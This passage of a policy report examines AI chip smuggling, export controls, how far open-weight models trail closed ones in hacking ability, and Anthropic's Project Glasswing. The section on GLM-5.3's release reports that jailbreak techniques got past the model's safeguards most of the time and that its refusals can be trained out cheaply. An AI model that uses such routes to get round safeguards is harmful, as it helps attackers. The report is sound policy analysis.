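Prosecutors announced that case in March 2026, when they arrested Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that he has pleaded not guilty and that prosecutors have not charged the company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest the total was at least half of the $2.5 billion. Most other cases are much smaller. One in Florida, described in TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*, involved 400 A100s,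 an older Nvidia chip.

Prosecution and policy have sometimes conflicted. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against chip smugglers. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026).

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark CyberScoop quoted when prosecutors brought charges. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

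The testimony shows that chips are being smuggled, but not how many. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complained that senators pressed Huang for the number of chips that went to Megaspeed and did not get one. Nvidia may not know the overall total, because a company can follow the rules on every sale and still not know where its chips end up. According to Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Nvidia billed 18 per cent of its revenue in its 2025 financial year to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent there.

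The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips provided about 15 million H100-equivalents for 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is over 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's upper bound. Both estimates could be right if smuggling continued to grow in 2026, because SemiAnalysis was writing eleven months after the end of the period Epoch covered.

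### What a 1 per cent leak can train

If 1 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents leaked to one developer, that developer would have the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would together perform 8 × 10¹⁹ a second and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

The stock has grown a lot since the end of 2025. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock in December 2026 is roughly 45 to 60 million chips, depending on which rate is closer for 2026. One per cent of 50 million is 500,000 chips, which could finish the same run in six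 days.

This arithmetic assumes that all the chips are in one place or joined by very fast connections, because chips training a single model have to exchange results constantly. Much of the smuggling described in press reports is small-scale. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company with 300 H100s would need 26 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a thousand such companies would be no faster unless they pooled their chips. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases each allegedly involved more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it isn't public how many went to the same buyer. Owners also use many of their chips to run models for customers instead of training new ones.

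A more useful measure of a leak is how it compares with the number of chips one developer needs to complete a given training run within a year.

| Training run | Chips needed | Share of 20 million | Share of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 0.4% | 0.16% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 790,000 | 4% | 1.6% |

A leak of 3 per cent is far too much if the aim is to prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the aim is to prevent a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, the same leak would have been just about tolerable in 2025, even if every leaked chip had gone to one developer. The share that can safely leak falls about tenfold a year if, each year, the world's stock of computing power grows 3.3-fold and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third.

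### Legal sales and rented chips

Smuggling is only one way for Chinese developers to get American compute. Between the H20's launch in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025, China's legal imports of that chip alone were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, a third of the median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

The January 2026 rule could allow much more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters apply to sell H200s to China if, among other conditions, American buyers face no delays and total shipments to China stay below half the number shipped to American customers. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100. If American customers had received a million H200s, the cap would permit 500,000 for China. China might not buy them, since Beijing had already restricted imports of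 the H20.

Legal chip sales to China may leave fewer chips for buyers elsewhere rather than add to the world's supply. CNAS (2026) judged that chip production had come to limit the growth of AI compute.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out these rentals because they were generally legal until November 2026. At the Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The amount of compute involved is unclear, so estimates of China's total supply are probably too low.

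The new rule requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips would take about ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 38 days for one of 10²⁴. The limit is therefore a substantial obstacle to Chinese companies renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, but a much smaller one to their reproducing an older capability once better algorithms have reduced the computing power it requires. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

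Access to rented chips is easier to end than access to smuggled ones. A data centre can cut off a customer, whereas the United States has little hope of recovering a chip from inside China. But a customer that has already downloaded the weights of a model it trained on rented chips keeps that model after losing access.

### Delay and prevention

Some evidence suggests that the controls failed. The median estimate of smuggled compute roughly equals what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also kept building capable models, mostly on foreign chips. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

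Yet China's share of the world's compute stayed small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts it at about 10 per cent of all AI compute since 2022, including chips made in China, compared with 72 per cent for the United States. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, so domestic production has not filled the gap.

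The controls don't explain all of this, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do and would probably have bought fewer chips anyway. The quality of China's chips is better evidence that the controls had an effect. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of their computing power. Its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere, as one would expect if buyers could not legally get the best ones.

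Smuggling narrowed the US lead over China in AI compute but left most of it intact. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 15 million H100-equivalents. China had about 1.9 million including smuggled chips, an eighth as much. If American compute grows 3.3-fold a year, China was where the United States had been 21 months earlier. Without smuggling, the gap would have been 25 months. Smuggling saved China about four months, or between two and nine across Epoch's range. These figures measure the gap in compute rather than capability, and rented chips would shorten it further. Delay was the stated purpose of at least some of the rules. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, described those of December 2024 as aimed at "delaying China's development of advanced AI".

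Even without any smuggling, the controls would not have prevented China from developing a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP. China had obtained 1.2 million H100-equivalents by other means, 150 times the number needed to complete such a run in a year. To prevent this, the United States would have had to block nearly all legal sales, stop China from making its own chips, and end almost all smuggling.

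Smuggling matters more for larger runs. Suppose the best-equipped Chinese developer could use a tenth of the country's chips for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP. The run would take 6.6 years with only legal and domestic chips, or 4.3 years with smuggled chips as well. Neither is practical, so the developer would do better to wait. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same capability would take 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, which legal and domestic chips could supply in eight months. Stricter enforcement would lengthen that wait somewhat, but the benefit to everyone else would last only until some developer, Chinese or American, published the weights of a model with the same capability.

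## Hacking ability in open-weight models, 2025 to 2026

Government testers have tracked the spread of one dangerous capability, hacking, almost month by month. In April 2026, only two AI models could complete a long simulated attack on a company's network. Their American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, kept the weights private. Less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that wrote working attacks about as often as one of those two. A single company made this possible by publishing its model's weights, so preventing it would have required every developer of such a model to comply by keeping the weights private.

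### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". A model starts inside a fictional company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model had finished it before April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then finished in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026). By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed an attack on a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

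Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 through its own servers.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, followed over the summer. Z.ai, a Beijing company that earned $105 million in 2025, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights later that month.

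AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview had finished it three times in April, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

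Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to take control of it. The testers used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On average, the leading US models gained the highest level of control for 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them.

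GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on this kind of task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested both models for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In a second test, which used flaws in various open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4 per cent of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none.

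Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but Z.ai's own figures are similar. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. The score includes partial successes. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent in a slightly different set-up. Closed models had improved by then, and the same card lists two of them above 76 per cent.

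### How AISI measured the lag

AISI's main study of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was published in July. It matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates.

They used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing one particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security, while the hardest 8 require over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The second used simulated networks, including The Last Ones. Each model had ten attempts there, of up to 100 million tokens each.

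On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On the networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5, a 45-fold difference. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other companies' servers, so its real costs may have differed.

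AISI gave the network results less weight because they come from only a few networks. None had active defenders, and models were not penalized for triggering alarms. When a model stalls, it may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The study matched open models only with closed ones released up to February, before the April jump. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump, but they did so on a similar schedule. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's newest model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new networks with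 stronger security. The two performed about equally, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, four and five months after Mythos 5 was released.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated a longer lag in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined hacking tests into an index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Estimates of the lag in general AI capabilities are shorter, with Epoch AI putting the average since January 2026 at four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

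| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | Writing exploits | GLM-5.3 | Almost 5 months |
| Barry, October | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December | Simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months |
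| Epoch AI, May | General capabilities | Average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December | General capabilities | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws, Z.ai reports 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and between 83 and 84 per cent for two leading closed models, which would mean no lag. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks with a six-hour limit and the closed models completed 247 and 293. Even that comparison is rough because, as noze's *GLM-5.3* explains, Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's speed and doesn't list the closed models among those it tested itself.

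Developers can also tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the agency had never published. On hacking, CAISI agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6.

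The choice of dates matters less, but it still changes the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a month further behind if we count to the release of its weights instead of to when Moonshot first sold access. The weight release is usually the right date to use for proliferation.

### The lag behind unreleased models

All these estimates measure the lag from when a company releases a closed model or gives outsiders access to it, but the company had the capability earlier. If it finished a model three months before release, and an open-weight model matched it five months after release, the full lag was eight months. The company may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May was already stronger than the April version, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model.

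The estimates also cover only capabilities that open models have already matched. Nobody yet knows how long open models will take to match the strongest closed models of December 2026.

The developer of a new model, and any government it briefs, can start preparing before the model is released, so the longer lag is useful to them. A bank or software company can't test its systems against the model until it has access, so the lag behind released models is more realistic for them. But followers also have unreleased models. Z.ai was already testing GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August. A government that wants to stop a rival from having a capability therefore has less time than one that only wants to keep it off the internet.

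### How the followers caught up with less compute

Epoch AI's estimates for slightly older models suggest that followers needed much less training compute than the leaders. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it marks this figure as speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh as much. On Epoch's general capabilities index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, with overlapping margins of error.

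Better algorithms probably explain only part of this. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, it falls about threefold in the time between these two models, leaving nearly a factor of four unexplained. GPT-5 may have been inefficient for its size, Moonshot may be better than average at using compute, or the estimate for GPT-5 may be wrong. Moonshot may also have distilled its model from better ones.

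The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, and alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export rules restrict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports both allegations and includes no reply from Moonshot. Some researchers suspected Z.ai of distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to make GLM-5.2, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, thenote.app's summary of an Axios story.

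According to The Decoder, the test results support the allegation against Moonshot. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer who copied Claude's answers would collect plenty about programming but very little about exploits. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that exploits are hard and Moonshot hadn't trained for them.

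GLM-5.3 is some evidence that a follower can develop this ability without copying it. Only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, and the filters on Anthropic's public models should have kept most exploit-writing out of any distilled data. Yet GLM-5.3 wrote exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai attributes this to further training of the base model also used for GLM-5.2, in longer and more varied task environments. The company says hacking ability grew "faster than we expected" during this training. Distillation could still have helped with the general coding skill needed to write exploits.

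If Z.ai's account is right, ExploitBench scores more than doubled in two months without a new first-stage training run. A compute threshold that counted only the first stage would not have distinguished GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. The thresholds in current laws might not have covered either model. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 each used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's stricter duties begin, although the newer models may have used more.

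The followers also didn't need smuggled chips for training runs of this size. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 2,000 H100s could complete a run like Kimi K2.5's in twelve weeks, and China had legally bought or made 600 times that many. At $3 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $12 million. Smuggled and rented chips would help more with experiments before the run, long additional training like GLM-5.3's, and serving customers.

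### Why one release is enough

As AISI points out, a company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Z.ai posted GLM-5.3 on the website Hugging Face, which has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a single month. That number includes repeat and automated downloads, but even a few hundred separate copies would make a recall hopeless.

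By 2 September, within about a week of the release, several groups had made the model easier to run by posting compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely to save memory. One set already had 74,544 downloads. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum memory needed at 217 gigabytes, about as much as three H100s hold. According to noze, the model card also lists ways to run the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so users don't need Nvidia hardware.

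Safeguards built into the weights gave little protection. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused when asked to build exploits for ten ExploitBench tasks without any stated harmful intent. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Someone who has the weights can also train the refusals out, which Vonk says costs about $1,200 for GLM-5.3.

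Z.ai's licence contains one restriction. A company with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue must pass a security review by Z.ai before it sells access to the model. This covers the largest cloud companies, which have the most to lose from helping criminals, and exempts all smaller sellers.

Once such a model is public, the safeguards on closed models restrict access only to capabilities that the public model lacks. Saxe made this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, before GLM-5.3 existed. A criminal group can run GLM-5.2 without being monitored, and may gain more from it than from a stronger model it cannot access.

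### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks after announcing the model, saying it wanted to complete security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It had published GLM-5.2's weights on the day it announced that model. Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 before the release, and Z.ai promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

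Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai was under commercial pressure to release the model, which it was advertising as a rival to Anthropic's. Its delay is therefore some evidence that a developer outside any agreement may still hold back a model it believes is dangerous.

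The evidence is weak, however. The weights came out on 25 August according to noze and on 28 August according to KIberblick, so the delay lasted 11 to 14 days, a small addition to a lag of nearly five months. Moonshot had planned an 11-day gap between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights and, according to Wagner, did not give safety as the reason. The extra work on safeguards also seems to have achieved little, since Anthropic's testers easily got past them a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai conceded it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

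Researchers soon showed that an attacker could use the weights to turn security fixes into exploits. Software developers often publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, and anyone who reads it can work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how a team at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for the Firefox browser. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure Firefox users to a malicious web page.

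It is less clear whether the release did much harm. In early October, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. Later that month, a run of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed, which became known as "Black October", and more hacks were reported. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. Nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 caused the increase, and defenders and users of closed models were also searching for flaws at the time. Defenders have used open models too. Hugging Face, for example, had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems.

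If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3, comparable hacking ability would have reached open-weight models at most about three months later, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a stronger model than Mythos Preview. Several other developers might also have released something similar. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers that build highly capable models and publish the weights. If each of the seven had a 90 per cent chance of holding back a model like GLM-5.3, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would do so is 48 per cent.

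## Project Glasswing and what a few months of delay can buy

If keeping one hacking model off the internet would have required restraint from at least seven Chinese developers, governments might do better to assume that such models will spread and prepare for them. This approach requires much less cooperation from outsiders. The leading developers have to hold a model back for a few months, and defenders have to use that time well. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, which gives some evidence of how much defenders can do before everyone else catches up.

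### The case for adapting

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes rules with a frontier target from rules with a fixed-capability target. The first kind applies to whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and those will keep needing a lot of compute. The second is meant to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from people who would misuse it. Reaching a fixed capability takes less compute every year, so enforcement has to become more intrusive and still works less well. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

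She proposes making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and the point when it is widely available. Delaying open releases lengthens the buffer by making it end later, and better testing and forecasting lengthen it by making it start earlier. Only the delay depends on what rival developers do.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places such measures on a causal chain: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Chip rules and limits on release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three by helping society avoid the harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against attacks on infrastructure, for example, governments could get better at detecting intruders, give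 defenders AI tools, and keep spare capacity and repair plans ready. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls. Falling costs are one reason they give for not relying on controls alone. They also point out that safeguards fail, weights leak, and a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical researchers.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of controls in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They consider chip export controls a modest measure that does little to stop dangerous capabilities from becoming widely accessible. Preventing that would require a government to restrict open-weight models and perhaps even paid access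 to closed ones, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still undo those restrictions. Their main precedent is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. Such tools have long outperformed humans and are free to download, yet they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

The weak point of this programme, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, is that it needs action from far more people than non-proliferation does, and the US government has a poor record of organising it. But containing a model is a weakest-link problem, since one release is enough to defeat it, while defending against the model is closer to a total-effort problem, in which each participant's work adds protection. A hospital that secures its network is safer even if the hospital next door does nothing, so 80 per cent participation still provides a good deal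 of protection. Shared software is an exception, because one unrepaired flaw in a widely used library exposes everyone who relies on it.

### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. They were to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some partners also used the model to write repairs, but the much larger sum for model use suggests that Anthropic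 expected finding flaws to cost more than fixing them.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them. Anthropic was reluctant to expand access much further without strong enough safeguards against misuse, which no developer had yet built.

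Compute was another limit. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), officials gave a shortage of compute as one important reason when the White House reportedly stalled a wider rollout. In mid-June, the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. Defenders need the same scarce chips as everyone else, and a hasty restriction can use up some of the time it was meant to provide.

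In the same June announcement, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 twelve weeks later. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that "those models have now arrived." In October, Anthropic replaced the single programme with three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one.

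### Many flaws found, few fixed

Glasswing's members found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

How many of the 10,000 the partners have repaired is hard to say. As KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, a company like Microsoft or Cisco can fix its own software without the result ever appearing in Anthropic's public records. Those records cover only open-source projects. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

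| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about, compared with 12 per cent by Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck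 sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

Both percentages understate the project's speed, because many of the reports were new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows the ledger growing from 2,736 entries on 8 September to 7,349 on 2 November. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of these entries were less than two months old. But most of the older flaws remained unfixed too. The ledger held about 2,500 flaws in September, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports. Even if every fix since then was for one of those flaws, maintainers had repaired between 9 and 25 per cent of them, depending on whose count one uses.

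Human labour is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company manually reviewed about 6,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months. At that rate, the roughly 28,000 that nobody had yet reviewed or forwarded would take more than two years, and the models were still finding new ones. Anthropic therefore began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which shifted the review work to the maintainers without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones.

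AI can't yet take over the repairs either, at least for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route to an attack without changing how the program behaved, and some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying problem in place. Companies working on their own code seem to do better. Anthropic reported that customers of its security product had used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report.

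### Which flaws matter

A low repair rate matters less if attackers ignore most of the flaws, as they seem to. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. They recommend setting priorities by how likely an attack is, how exposed the system is and how much damage would follow.

Defenders could therefore get most of the benefit from a small fraction of the repairs, if they knew which ones to make. VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 9 November, far too many to treat as equally urgent. If attackers would use, for illustration, 1 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported, that would be about 51 flaws. If maintainers fixed 629 at random, those would include only about six of the 51.

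So far attackers have exploited 2 of the 442 recorded flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, or about 0.5 per cent. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the rate would also be low if defenders had fixed the important flaws first, and the numbers are too small to distinguish between the two explanations. Attackers also do not seem to rely on AI very much yet. The security company Rapid7 found AI use in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*), although GLM-5.3 was available for only the last month or so of that quarter.

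### When publishing a fix helps attackers

Fixes can also help attackers, who may study them before users install them. In June, Mythos produced working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). At the time, an attacker would have needed access to one of the best closed models, or a lot of skill.

By October, an open-weight model could compromise Firefox. In an Epoch AI study, GLM-5.3 compromised six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per release, and its fastest success took 12. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that none of the companies providing the model blocked the work. The researchers had also spent over $100,000 on preparation and early tests, which a real attacker might not be able to afford. They spent about as much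 again trying to compromise Google's Chrome browser and failed, but warned that a stronger open model might succeed.

Mozilla had been one of Glasswing's success stories, but five months after it fixed those 271 flaws, an open model could still break into every Firefox release the researchers tried. Google was a Glasswing partner from the start, and the model failed to break into its browser. Two browsers are too few to show whether early access made the difference. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

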